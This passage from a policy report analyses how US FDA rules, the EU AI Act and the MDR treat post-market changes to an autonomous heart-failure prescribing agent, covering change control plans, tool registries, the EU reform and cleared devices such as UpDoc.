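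Both laws apply to each change, so the stricter answer prevails. The guidance predates the Digital Omnibus, so it still gives the old starting date for the high-risk rules.

### What the Commission proposed in December 2025

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed a broad revision of the MDR and the parallel regulation on laboratory tests. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), COM(2025) 1023, would give PCCPs a legal basis in EU device law. Notified bodies would have to sort changes into those a manufacturer can make without prior notification, those it can make without prior approval, and those it can make only after approval. "Where appropriate", the notified body and the manufacturer "shall agree on a predetermined change control plan".

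For the heart-failure agent, a notified body might put a corrected spelling mistake in the first group, a database release that only adds warnings in the second and a new foundation model in the third. A plan could move some changes out of the third group. According to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, plans are expected to let manufacturers make agreed changes without seeking new approval. They could cover any kind of device, as well as changes to the quality management system.

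The legal basis is less direct than in the United States, where section 515C exempts the manufacturer itself. The EU provision would be in Annex VII, which sets out the duties of notified bodies. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) notes that notified bodies would first have to write the new categories into their procedures and contracts, so manufacturers might wait some time for relief after the law takes effect.

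A US plan also goes to a single public agency, whereas the EU had 51 notified bodies under the MDR when the Commission made its proposal. Most are private companies that charge manufacturers for assessments. The Commission's evaluation found that they apply the rules unevenly. One might accept "the vendor updates the interaction data weekly" as a plan, while another might demand a test protocol for each release. A regulation adopted in 2026 sets uniform requirements for their assessments, which may narrow the differences, but nobody has yet seen how they would judge a plan for an agent.

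Other parts of the proposal would reduce scheduled checks. Certificates, which now last five years at most, would generally have no expiry date, and notified bodies would carry out periodic reviews instead. Where there are no safety issues, they would audit the manufacturer only every two years. A vendor that revises its database weekly would issue about 104 releases between audits. Some software would also move to a lower risk class. Software that moved to class I would usually need no notified body, so it would no longer be high-risk as a medical device under the AI Act.

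### Taking medical devices out of the AI Act's direct requirements

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The high-risk rules apply in full to products under Section A, which currently includes the MDR. The proposal would move the MDR to Section B. Article 2(2) of the Act exempts products under Section B from almost all of those rules, leaving little more than the classification rule, the Commission's duty to review the Act and some amendments to other product laws. Suppliers of foundation models would keep their separate duties, which apply to the model, not the device.

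The Commission could reintroduce AI requirements through secondary legislation under the MDR. The proposal says that it "may" do so "where needed", taking into account Chapter III, Section 2, of the AI Act, which covers risk management, logging, human oversight and accuracy. The two provisions most directly relevant to an agent whose tools change are in other sections. Section 5 requires a system to be reassessed after a substantial modification, and Section 3 requires suppliers to agree in writing on the help a provider needs. The Commission could copy these provisions too, but that wording does not refer to them.

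If it did not, the MDR would still require the heart-failure agent's manufacturer to get approval for changes, and its rules for class III devices are in some respects stricter than the AI Act's. But the manufacturer would lose its legal right to technical information from the database vendor.

### The dispute over a single regime

The argument for a single regime is that applying two laws to the same product duplicates work and delays useful devices. The European Commission warns in its proposal that applying both could create overlapping requirements and stifle innovation. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* (Semedo, Valpaços and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 academic studies published between 2018 and 2025. Of these, 62 reported problems with the regulatory framework, more than with data, certification or any other area. The studies describe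 conflicting approaches to risk management and post-market surveillance, and a lack of harmonised standards on subjects including change management. Some companies were using FDA guidance to help them through the European process.

The review shows that the complaint is widespread, but it measures how often authors raise the problem, not how much the problem costs. Most of the studies were also written before anyone had experience of the two laws operating together, since the high-risk rules do not yet apply. The Commission expects the whole package to save more than €3 billion a year, though that figure covers far more than AI. The Commission judged a formal impact assessment unnecessary. Companies and business associations sent about 61% of the 427 responses to its call for evidence, and consumer organisations sent one.

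Like the Commission, speakers at an industry conference in Barcelona called for simpler rules, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*. But a single regime could still be unclear. Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, reports that even the trade association MedTech Europe thinks the drafting on AI isn't legally clear enough. Manufacturers would have to guess what the secondary legislation will require until it exists. Trevino, who writes mainly about laboratory tests, also argues that several of the changes remove an outside check but keep the manufacturer's underlying obligation, so mistakes would surface later and cost more to correct.

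The most pointed opposition has come from the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies. In September 2026, as EU health ministers met, its *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned of a "Sektor-Exit", meaning that medical devices as a sector would leave the AI Act under cover of the MDR reform. The association's members include notified bodies, which earn fees from the assessments that the reform would cut back, and this is a reason for caution about its general defence of testing. But the proposal itself supports the specific warning, because it would remove binding requirements at once and would allow, but not require, the Commission to replace them.

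The Digital Omnibus already mandates a review of overlapping requirements by August 2027. As a middle course, that review could be used to remove real duplication while leaving the rest of the Act in force for medical devices. This would not satisfy manufacturers who object to being subject to two laws at all, but it seems the safer choice for agents, because the MDR has no close equivalent of the Act's rules on logging and supplier cooperation.

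The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both agree to the reform. In the Parliament, the health committee's lead member published a draft report with more than 130 amendments on 1 July 2026. The committee has since approved revisions that largely keep the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On 25 November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December.

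The Council adopted its position, or general approach, on 8 December 2026. The same day, the TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* welcomed some progress but warned that fewer independent tests and lower AI safety requirements could create safety gaps, which suggests that the ministers also want to loosen the AI rules. It proposed reducing testing and costs only for manufacturers with a proven record of quality and safety, rather than for all. Pharma Deutschland's *MDR-Reform* objected instead that the Council had kept a duty to renew certificates. But Pharma Deutschland overlooks a benefit of renewing an agent's certificate, which gives the notified body a fixed occasion to compare the current product with the one it first assessed.

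The two institutions still have to agree on a common text. If they do so before August 2028 and keep the move to Section B, the AI Act's high-risk requirements may never apply directly to the heart-failure agent. If negotiations run past that date, the agent's manufacturer will have to prepare for requirements that lawmakers may soon withdraw.

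## One agent and six changes under the three regimes

The heart-failure agent can change in at least six ways after it reaches the market, and the three regimes treat several of these changes differently. This comparison assumes that the agent entered the US market through De Novo classification without a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), that it is a class III device in the EU, and that the AI Act's high-risk rules already apply, which is expected from August 2028. The agent prescribes on its own from the start in every case except the last, in which a hospital changes it from advising to prescribing.

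For the US analysis, the most useful text is the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), which covers devices with 510(k) clearance or De Novo classification. Changes that only strengthen cybersecurity or restore the original specification rarely need a new submission. Other changes are likely to need one if they create or alter a risk of serious harm that the device does not already control, require a new or altered safeguard against such harm, or could significantly affect clinical performance, for better or worse.

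### A revised guideline and a revised database

A medical society publishes a new edition of its heart-failure guideline, which now permits 50 mg of spironolactone at a slightly higher potassium level. If the manufacturer keeps its own copy of the guideline and updates it, it has changed its product. Some patients' doses will rise, so the manufacturer would probably need a new submission, even if the new edition leads to better care. A PCCP could avoid that submission. The PCCPs for antibiotic breakpoints are a close precedent, because an outside body revises those medical thresholds too.

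If the agent instead reads the guideline from the society's website on every run, the manufacturer can argue that the text is an input, like a patient's blood test, and not part of the device. That argument is reasonable when the guideline is one of many documents the agent consults, but less convincing when the agent takes its dosing limits from that guideline alone, because the text then works like a component of the device.

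Nannini and colleagues treat retrieval as normal operation under the AI Act if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it. A provider can foresee a new edition but not its contents, so a sensible assessment would limit its effect, for example by setting a maximum dose that applies regardless of the guideline. Under the MDR, loading the new edition is a planned change, and the manufacturer needs prior approval if the change could affect safety or performance.

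The interaction database raises a harder question because the vendor can alter it without changing its interface. Suppose the vendor downgrades the warning about spironolactone and trimethoprim after doctors complain of too many alerts. One of the FDA's hypothetical examples shows how the agency would view this change if the manufacturer had made it. In the example, the maker of a surgical robot lets the instrument tip move further before the robot stops, to reduce false alarms. The maker concludes from its own analysis that the new limit is safe, but the FDA still expects a new submission because the change alters a safeguard against serious harm, as downgrading the interaction warning would.

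The US rule fits poorly when the vendor makes the change. The regulation covers a device that is "about to be significantly changed or modified", which does not specify who makes the change but implies that somebody can submit beforehand. However, the FDA expects manufacturers to know which versions of off-the-shelf software their devices contain, so a manufacturer could not easily plead ignorance.

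A PCCP that lists vendor updates might even leave the manufacturer worse off if the vendor can send them straight to the agent. The manufacturer may then be unable to test an update in advance as its plan requires, and the FDA treats it as a deviation when a manufacturer does not or cannot follow its plan.

In the EU, the answer depends on whether the first assessment covered downgrades (AI Act) and whether the database is part of the approved device (MDR). The MDCG's test for older devices somewhat supports treating the downgrade as significant, because it lists silencing or removing an alarm system as a significant design change. The analogy is loose, since one database entry is not a whole alarm system.

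### A similar tool from the manufacturer

The manufacturer adds a second dose calculator to the catalogue. This changes the device, but whether the change needs a US submission depends on the existing safeguards. In another FDA example, the maker of a brain-activity monitor adds a third measurement to the monitor's display. A wrong number could already lead to a misdiagnosis, but an error in the new calculation is a new cause of that hazard. Nothing in the cleared monitor controls this cause, so the FDA expects a new submission.

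A second dose calculator also creates a new way to arrive at a wrong dose. If the order-entry tool already rejects any dose above a fixed limit for the patient's kidney function, the manufacturer can argue that the device controls this new cause of error too. The manufacturer would still have to consider whether the calculator could significantly affect clinical performance.

This change suits a PCCP best of the six, since it resembles the addition of new phones in the FDA's skin-lesion example. Under the AI Act, the provider can cover the new calculator in its first assessment. Under the MDR, the manufacturer needs approval if the calculator could affect safety or performance.

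The manufacturer also has to define what makes a tool "similar". The MDCG's treatment of stents offers a possible model. A new stent whose length falls between two certified lengths is not a significant change, but one outside the certified range is. A dose calculator could likewise have a certified range of kidney function, patient age and dose. However, an engineer can expect a 20 mm stent to behave much like 18 mm and 22 mm stents, whereas two calculators that accept the same inputs may still give different doses for the same patient. The agent could also switch most of its calls from the original calculator to a second one simply because the second is higher in the list. The manufacturer would therefore have to test the whole agent with both calculators listed.

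### A tool that nobody assessed

An open registry is a public directory where anyone can publish tools and an agent can find them while it runs. Suppose a patient takes a herbal product that the agent's interaction checker does not cover. The agent searches the registry, finds a herb–drug checker by an unknown author and relies on its answer.

The manufacturer's decision to let the agent search the registry is easier to regulate than the author's publication of the tool or the agent's selection of it. Under US law, the premarket evidence has to cover the agent's selections, but no evidence covers a tool the manufacturer has never seen. A PCCP would not help, because "any tool in the registry" is far less specific than the FDA recommends. If the manufacturer switched on registry access after authorisation, it would probably need a new submission.

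Under the AI Act, the agent's call to the herb–drug checker falls outside normal operation as Nannini and colleagues define it, because the tool is not in the documented catalogue. But if the agent calls the tool once and keeps nothing from it, the AI system has arguably not changed. Even if the call amounted to a substantial modification, the original provider would remain responsible, because no hospital or other third party would have made the modification. The provider might learn little about the tool, since developers of free, open-source tools have no duty to cooperate.

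The same difficulty arises under the MDR. The MDCG's example of a new channel to other systems fits the decision to open the registry much better than it fits a single call.

### A new foundation model

Some suppliers update a foundation model without changing its address, so the agent changes immediately. Others release a new version and let the manufacturer choose when to adopt it. A manufacturer that adopts a new version has clearly changed its device. The FDA advises that a complete rewrite of a core algorithm may require a new submission even if the performance claims and risks stay the same, because it may affect performance indirectly. Replacing the foundation model is at least as large a change, because the model selects every tool call and interprets every result.

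Replacing the foundation model is closer to the MDCG's example of an algorithm change that may alter diagnosis or therapy than to an operating system update, so an EU manufacturer would need MDR approval before adopting the new version. The manufacturer might prefer the operating system comparison, because the MDCG generally treats updates to standard systems such as Windows as non-significant, but an operating system does not choose a patient's dose. Under the AI Act, the need for a new assessment would depend on whether the first one covered such replacements.

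Advance authorisation is possible in principle but difficult, because a manufacturer cannot describe a model that its supplier has not built yet. It could only specify the tests that any successor must pass. The FDA is considering whether suppliers could help. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency asked in its August 2026 discussion paper about master files for foundation models, which would let a supplier give the FDA confidential information directly. The discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance.

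An unannounced model update puts the manufacturer in the same position as an unannounced database revision, except that the update can affect every decision the agent makes, not just those about one pair of drugs. The best protection is a contract for a fixed version, but the manufacturer has to move to another model once the supplier withdraws that version.

### From advice to action

A hospital buys a version of the agent that only advises cardiologists. After a successful year, the hospital's IT department connects the agent to the order-entry system, and its recommendations become prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The model is the same, but errors that a cardiologist would have caught can now reach the patient.

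The EU rules deal with this case fairly clearly. The MDCG treats replacing required user input with a closed-loop algorithm as a significant change, and the cardiologist's approval is such an input. Under Article 16 of the MDR, the hospital takes on the manufacturer's duties. Removing the doctor also affects human oversight, so the hospital becomes the provider under the AI Act unless the first assessment covered autonomous prescribing. But Schnurr points out that the Act does not appear to oblige whoever modifies a system to tell its original provider. The manufacturer may therefore keep sending the hospital updates tested only on the version that advises.

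US law is less clear. The prescribing agent is a device even if the advising agent was exempt. But the duty to submit a 510(k) for a change falls on a person who has the device in commercial distribution, and a hospital that connects software for its own patients may not be distributing it. If the manufacturer supplied or advertised the connection, it has changed the intended use and must seek FDA authorisation. If the hospital built the connection itself, it is unclear whether anyone has to submit anything. A PCCP cannot cover the change because it must keep the device within its intended use. The manufacturer could instead seek authorisation for both versions at the outset.

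The FDA's discussion paper may eventually make this step more important in US law. According to Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the paper describes a range from purely informational outputs, such as a risk score, to autonomous actions, such as prescribing. The law firm Covington (2026) adds that risk generally rises as software becomes more directive or autonomous.

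### The answers side by side

In the table, "settled" means a legal text or official guidance answers the question fairly directly. "Interpretation" means the answer rests on an argument a regulator could reject. The MDR column does not mention advance authorisation because the MDR currently has no equivalent of a PCCP.

| Change | Who made it | US law | AI Act | MDR (class III) | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
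| New edition of a guideline | Publisher, or the manufacturer if it loads the edition | Counts if the manufacturer loads it (settled); doubtful if the agent reads it live (interpretation). PCCP possible | No new assessment if the first one covered such revisions (interpretation) | Approval if the manufacturer loads it and doses could change (settled); doubtful if the agent reads it live (interpretation) | Manufacturer |
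| Altered interaction database | Vendor | Counts if the database is a component (interpretation). PCCP possible if the manufacturer can test each release first | New assessment if the revision was unforeseen and affects compliance (interpretation) | Approval if the database is part of the approved device (interpretation) | Manufacturer, with the vendor's help under the AI Act |
| Similar tool added | Manufacturer | Counts (settled); need for a submission depends on existing safeguards (interpretation). PCCP possible | No new assessment if the first one covered the tool (settled); how exactly it must describe the tool is open (interpretation) | Approval if it could affect safety or performance (settled) | Manufacturer |
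| Unassessed tool from an open registry | Agent, with access the manufacturer gave it | Opening the registry counts; a single call probably does not (interpretation). PCCP very unlikely | Outside normal operation, but perhaps not a change to the system (interpretation) | Approval for opening the registry (interpretation) | Manufacturer |
| Updated foundation model | Supplier, or the manufacturer if it adopts a new version | Adoption counts and probably needs a submission (settled); doubtful for an unannounced update (interpretation). PCCP possible but hard to write | No new assessment if the first one covered such updates (interpretation) | Approval for adoption (settled); doubtful for an unannounced update (interpretation) | Manufacturer, with the supplier's help under the AI Act |
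| Order entry connected | Hospital | Result is a device (settled); hospital's duty to submit is doubtful (interpretation). No PCCP | Hospital becomes the provider unless the first assessment covered this use (settled) | Hospital takes on the manufacturer's duties (settled) | Hospital in the EU; unclear in the US |

The only settled answers concern deliberate decisions by the manufacturer or the hospital. When an outside company or the agent itself changes the behaviour, all the answers are interpretations, but in practice the manufacturer has to deal with the consequences.

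### An authorised update that disturbs other systems

The six changes all affect the agent itself or something it uses directly. Schnurr's paper for the think tank CERRE describes a hospital in which an update causes trouble further away. The hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors, each with its own conformity assessment:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications within 30 days of surgery.
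- System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- System C monitors patients on the ward for signs of deterioration. It uses tighter alarm limits for high-risk patients and looser ones for low-risk patients, which reduces the number of alarms staff have to deal with.
- System D uses C's estimates to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

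A's provider then recalibrates its model on a larger and more recent group of patients, making it more accurate for elderly people. A change plan declared in advance covers this update, which is therefore probably not a substantial modification. But B and C may now receive scores outside the range on which their makers validated them, and C's performance may decline even though nobody has changed it.

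A better score could lead to worse care, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose A classes patients as high-risk above 10%. Its old version scored an 80-year-old at 12%, and its new version scores the same patient, more accurately, at 8%. C therefore switches to its looser limit and raises the alarm at a heart rate of 130 instead of 110. C's maker tested that limit on patients the old version had rated low-risk, few of whom resembled this patient. The alarm comes later, and by then D may already have recommended moving the patient to an ordinary ward.

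A's provider has followed its plan, and the providers of B and C have changed nothing. For devices with a PCCP, the FDA recommends telling users about updates that affect a device's performance, inputs or use, so a US hospital should hear about the new version of A. C's manufacturer might not hear about it. According to Schnurr, the AI Act also largely does not specify how companies in such a chain should notify one another. He leaves open how they should share responsibility, and identifies the Act's rules on supplier agreements and post-market monitoring as the most relevant.

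A supplier agreement helps only if C's provider has one with A's provider. The hospital linked the systems through its own information system, so it may be the only party that knows about every link. It is therefore best placed to demand notice of updates and to run the old and new versions of A side by side before switching.

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* describes a related problem, in which one agent's error becomes another agent's trusted input. It cites the MedSentry study, which found that such errors spread most easily when agents share a pool of information. In Schnurr's hospital, A's score is shared in much the same way. His example is more awkward for a regulator because A's new scores are not errors, and an inspector who examined the updated system would find an improvement.

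Schnurr's example is hypothetical, and he gives no evidence of how often such failures happen. But the heart-failure agent could easily have the same problem. If the hospital's laboratory adopted a more accurate formula for estimating kidney function, the dose calculator would receive systematically different values, even though the model, the tools and their databases had not changed.

### The dilemma over unassessed tools

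Open registries make any rule that relies on reassessment hard to apply. Suppose the heart-failure agent reviews 2,000 patients a month and 1% of the reviews involve a tool it has never called before. If each of those calls triggered a reassessment, the manufacturer would need 20 a month. Each could take months, while the patient needs a decision the same day. By the time the assessor finished, the author might have changed the tool.

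If calling a new tool doesn't trigger a reassessment, risk can build up unnoticed. Suppose each unassessed tool has an independent 1% chance of containing a dangerous error. After 50 tools, the chance that at least one contains such an error is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. After 100, it is about 63%. The FDA tries to prevent this by having manufacturers compare each modified version with the device it last cleared or originally authorised. But if calling a new tool does not count as a modification, nothing prompts the manufacturer to make the comparison.

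An alternative would be to assess the procedure for admitting tools instead of every tool. The manufacturer could set an automatic test that requires a new tool to answer several hundred known cases correctly before the agent may use it. This would work well for dose calculators, whose correct answers the manufacturer can establish in advance, but badly for the herb–drug checker, because the agent went to the registry to find information that the manufacturer did not have.

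The manufacturer could also separate tools that only return information from tools that act. Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider's most basic task is to list the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. With such a list, the manufacturer could allow unassessed lookup tools but not unassessed tools that place orders. But a wrong answer from a lookup tool can lead the agent to place a harmful order through an assessed tool, so the manufacturer would also need a gate that checks every order independently.

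US guidance leaves some room for this design, since a new cause of harm is less likely to require a submission if existing safeguards already control it. But the gate would still not catch the error if a false warning led the agent to withhold a needed drug.

### Whether a closed catalogue solves the problem

A simpler answer is to forbid unassessed tools, which removes the dilemma. With a closed catalogue, the agent can call only the tools that its assessment covered, and every addition goes through the manufacturer. A closed catalogue seems the right choice for the heart-failure agent, which needs only four tools.

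The manufacturer has to enforce the limit in software, because the model might not follow an instruction. Nannini and colleagues also want controls on an agent's privileges to sit outside the model, so that the surrounding software can refuse a forbidden call whatever the model requests. Even this would fail with some tools, such as a web browser or a tool that runs code, which take up one line each in the catalogue but give the agent an almost unlimited number of functions. Nannini and colleagues note that a draft European cybersecurity standard identifies open-ended code execution as a risk. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* also describes research agents that can build new tools for themselves.

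A closed catalogue also controls only some of the six changes. It stops the call to the registry and could stop the hospital from connecting order entry. But the guideline, the interaction database and the foundation model can change while the list of tools stays the same. To prevent this, the manufacturer would have to freeze their versions too, which would delay new safety warnings from reaching the agent.

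The loss of usefulness is harder to judge. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* argues that connecting an agent to another specialist model, archive or records system often makes it more useful in practice than further fine-tuning does, but the paper uses this as an organising idea and does not measure it. The oncology agent that Ferber and colleagues tested offers some support, since its score rose sharply with tools and documents. However, its developers chose those tools in advance, so the result does not show the value of letting an agent find new ones.

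A closed catalogue can be large. The same survey describes EyeAgent, which chooses among dozens of tools for eye care. But a large catalogue is harder to assess, because any two tools might interact unexpectedly, and thirty tools form 435 pairs. Models also tend to choose less accurately from longer lists, so a short catalogue may perform better than an open registry on routine cases.

The main drawback of a closed catalogue is in unusual cases. An agent that meets an unfamiliar herbal product should stop and refer the patient to a doctor. If 5% of the 2,000 monthly reviews ended this way and each took a doctor ten minutes, the referrals would take about 17 hours a month, compared with 333 hours if doctors did every review. But referral depends on the agent recognising that its tools do not cover the case. If it goes ahead anyway, the patient may be worse off than with an imperfect tool from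 the registry.

The disadvantage of a closed catalogue also depends on how quickly the manufacturer can add tools. In the United States, a PCCP could let it add a herb–drug checker as soon as the checker passed tests set in advance. In the EU, it would have to wait for the notified body's approval, so a closed catalogue will tend to fall further behind there unless lawmakers adopt the proposed reform.

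## Cleared devices and supervised trials

UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, appears to be the FDA-authorised device most similar to the heart-failure agent. It talks with patients and adjusts their insulin doses without a doctor approving each change. However, fixed rules calculate the doses, and the language model only handles the conversation. Two of the three teams that ARPA-H is paying to build heart-failure agents have chosen a similar design.

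### What the FDA cleared

In December 2025 the FDA (2025) found UpDoc substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older program that also calculates insulin doses. The review took 85 days.

A clinician sets up a plan for the patient in a web portal. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the plan specifies the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting them, the blood glucose targets and what to do about worrying symptoms. At home, the patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken by typing or speaking to the app. A glucose monitor can also send readings directly. The software then applies the clinician's rules and tells the patient the next dose.

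The clinician therefore supervises mainly by setting limits in advance. By default, a single adjustment can't exceed 20% of the dose. The clinician decides how often the dose may rise, from every three days to every ten, depending on the insulin. The dose can fall daily, but repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. The maximum dose matters as much as the limit on each step, because four 20% increases would double the dose (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

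The FDA's documents mention voice and chat but never a language model. The claim that one is involved comes from the company, which announced in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared the first medical software with "patient-facing" large language models. The law firms McGuireWoods and Steptoe link the announcement to the December clearance. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), which the consultancy published on the day of the announcement, left open the possibility of a second, newer clearance. It also noted that the public record doesn't identify the model, its version or its instructions.

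### Whether an agent passed review

UpDoc is only partly an agent. It acts without approval between steps, but the public evidence suggests that it does not choose the steps. Innolitics infers from the FDA record and the company's patents that the language model turns conversation into structured data and passes it to a fixed dosing program. The software connects to glucose monitors and patient records, but nothing suggests that the model can pick other tools or skip the dose calculation.

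The freedom to act was not new either, because the older d-Nav program already gave patients their next insulin dose under a clinician's prescription. The clearance therefore shows that a manufacturer can put a conversational interface on a dose calculator and still use the 510(k) route, although the FDA's Paulsen had said that generative AI products may need De Novo classification. But it is weak evidence that the FDA would clear an agent that decides whether to check for drug interactions.

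The main remaining risk is that the language model records information incorrectly. Suppose a patient says, "I felt shaky after lunch, but I'm fine now." Shakiness can be a sign of low blood sugar, so the rules should lower the dose or lock the app. If the model records no symptoms, the same rules may raise the dose even though they are working as designed.

The public documents contain little evidence about such errors. The company submitted software, cybersecurity and usability tests but no clinical studies. Stanford Medicine's *Alexa, manage my diabetes* describes an earlier randomised trial, run by Stanford researchers, of a voice app that adjusted insulin through a smart speaker. Innolitics regards that trial as the origin of UpDoc, but the trial ended in December 2022, more than a year before the company said publicly that it used language models. The trial can support the idea of adjusting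 insulin by voice, but not the accuracy of the current model.

The heart-failure agent could use the same design. Fixed rules would call the dose calculator and the interaction checker for every patient, and the model would only talk to patients and summarise their records. But the agent would lose much of the flexibility that makes it attractive, because it would have to refer every case the rules did not anticipate.

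### How many devices have a change plan

The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* lists 335 AI devices authorised in 2025 and 181 so far in 2026. Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), but the share is rising.

The oldest figures in the table come from *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2025). The 2023–2025 figures come from a study by Dabek and colleagues that RAPS reported. The last two rows come from Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* and *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026).

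| Period | AI devices authorised | With a PCCP | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years to the end of 2024 | 1,016 | 15 | 1.5% |
| 2023–2025 | 794 | 43 | 5.4% |
| 2025 | 295 | 30 | 10% |
| April–June 2026 | 86 | 12 | 14% |

The periods overlap, and the sources count differently, with Innolitics listing 40 fewer devices for 2025 than The Medical Futurist. The FDA had also already cleared one of the 12 plans in the last row with an earlier version of the same device. The upward trend is still clear.

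Dabek and colleagues call the low use of plans a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers to using them have not been identified. Use may be low partly because the alternative is fairly quick. A manufacturer that changes its own cleared device can often file a shorter application, known as a Special 510(k). In the second quarter of 2026, the FDA took a median of 29 days to decide these applications, compared with 170.5 days for traditional ones. Lunit used a Special 510(k) to change the model in its mammography software, and Imeka used one to extend its analysis of brain scans to adolescents.

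A company that updates its product once a year may see little reason to negotiate a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) if it can get each update cleared in a month. A company whose agent depends on an interaction database that is updated weekly has more reason to negotiate one, because the database vendor would issue about four more releases in the time the FDA took to clear one.

### What the plans allow

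UpDoc's plan is the most relevant to agents, and the FDA has published an unusually full description of it. The last column of the table gives the nearest equivalent for the heart-failure agent.

| Type of change | Examples from UpDoc's plan | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Default values and definitions | Glucose range; highest dose a clinician can set; symptoms the app recognises | A new potassium limit |
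| Drug references | Newly approved insulins; dosing ranges from guidelines | A new guideline edition |
| Dosing features | Counting carbohydrates; sliding scales | A new function in the dose calculator |
| Interface | Spanish or Mandarin; a new portal layout | The same |
| Data inputs | Apple HealthKit; a new glucose monitor | A home blood-pressure monitor |

Some of these changes affect safety directly. UpDoc may change the highest dose that clinicians can set, redefine the symptoms of low blood sugar, and add carbohydrate counting. The last seems a large change for a plan that must leave core clinical decisions unchanged, but the FDA may have accepted it because d-Nav already had that feature.

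The plan requires every modified version to pass all its software tests, imported data to match manually entered values exactly, and the dosing logic to remain deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose. These criteria are realistic only because the language model doesn't calculate the dose. The heart-failure agent could not meet a requirement to behave identically on every run, given how much agents' paths varied in Yagubyan's experiments. Its manufacturer would have to negotiate criteria based on rates, such as a maximum share of runs in which the agent omits the interaction check.

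The public description of UpDoc's plan also does not cover replacing the language model or rewording its instructions, so the company would have to assess either change under the ordinary rule for 510(k) devices.

Other plans cover more conventional changes. The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has already used its plan to retrain its model. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity on patients whose data was not used in training. It also had to do no worse than the old version in patient subgroups. The devices with plans in Innolitics' latest list include software that detects wheezing in lung recordings and software that looks for signs of a heart disease in electrocardiograms. Both take a defined input and return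 a defined result.

None of these sources describes a plan that lets a model choose among tools or retrieve from a changing collection of documents. The closest is UpDoc's permission to add data sources, but the manufacturer makes and tests each connection before release. Such a plan could still exist, because public summaries are often incomplete. In Dabek and colleagues' study, about 10% of the plans had no public list of modifications, and only 72% had all four elements the researchers looked for.

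### The ADVOCATE programme

ARPA-H's ADVOCATE programme will test agents with broader authority than UpDoc. According to ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE*, the agents should autonomously adjust medications, appointments, diet and exercise. ARPA-H announced the teams in September 2026, so the programme has no results yet.

Atman Health has published the most detail about its design. In *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care*, Hodson (2026) reports that a language model reads records and talks to patients, while a separate rules engine makes the clinical decisions. The engine contains more than 9,000 clinical criteria and 6,900 schedules for adjusting doses. It records the logic and evidence behind each recommendation. UpDoc's heart-failure agent will also rely on clinician-written rules. The third team, Tempus AI, is extending an existing patient app, and ARPA-H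 does not say whether rules or a model will make the decisions.

A rules engine makes changes easier to regulate. When a new guideline permits a higher dose of spironolactone, someone at Atman has to rewrite the relevant rule, which gives the company a dated change that it can test and, if necessary, submit to the FDA. But the company has to maintain thousands of rules, and an outdated rule can be as dangerous as an untested one. The language model still reads the records, so replacing the model could change the facts that reach the engine.

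The programme includes several layers of checking:

- Stanford University is building a supervisory system to monitor the agents in use. It filters out unusual cases, screens them against rules and then has an auditing agent examine them in depth.
- The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate technical performance and clinical outcomes independently.
- Duke University will test the agents in five health systems and at rural sites, using two different brands of patient-record software.
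- Kaiser Permanente will first run them in "shadow mode", in which the agent handles real cases without affecting care, and then in randomised trials.

Duke's part may produce the best evidence on tools, because the same agent will have to work with two record systems and researchers could see whether its behaviour differs between them. They would need to compare the same cases on both systems, since hospitals also differ in their patients and staff. A separate problem is that Stanford's auditing agent may itself depend on tools and documents that change.

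According to EverGlade's *ARPA-H Launches ADVOCATE to Transform Cardiovascular Care with Agentic AI*, the ADVOCATE programme runs for 39 months. The teams spend the first 24 developing and validating prototypes, and health systems spend the last 15 on large studies. ARPA-H can drop teams along the way. Atman plans to apply after a year for permission to use its unauthorised device in clinical studies, and to request De Novo classification within 24 months.

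That schedule is tight, because the two De Novo decisions on AI devices in the second quarter of 2026 took 328 and 485 days. At that pace, a request in month 24 would get an answer between about month 35 and month 40. Most or all of the large studies would then take place before the FDA authorised the agent, although the agency's involvement from the start may speed up its review.

### The UK's AI Airlock and Utah's prescription pilot

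The UK's device regulator, the MHRA, runs a regulatory sandbox called the AI Airlock. Manufacturers whose products fit badly under existing rules work with the agency on how to produce suitable evidence, but taking part does not authorise a product. The first phase included AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, which retrieves passages from clinical guidelines to answer health professionals' questions, so the MHRA has looked at retrieval in at least one real product. In February 2026, as part of the second phase, the agency held a workshop on language models that collected participants' opinions about simulated cases. Those opinions can reveal gaps in the rules but not how often a product fails.

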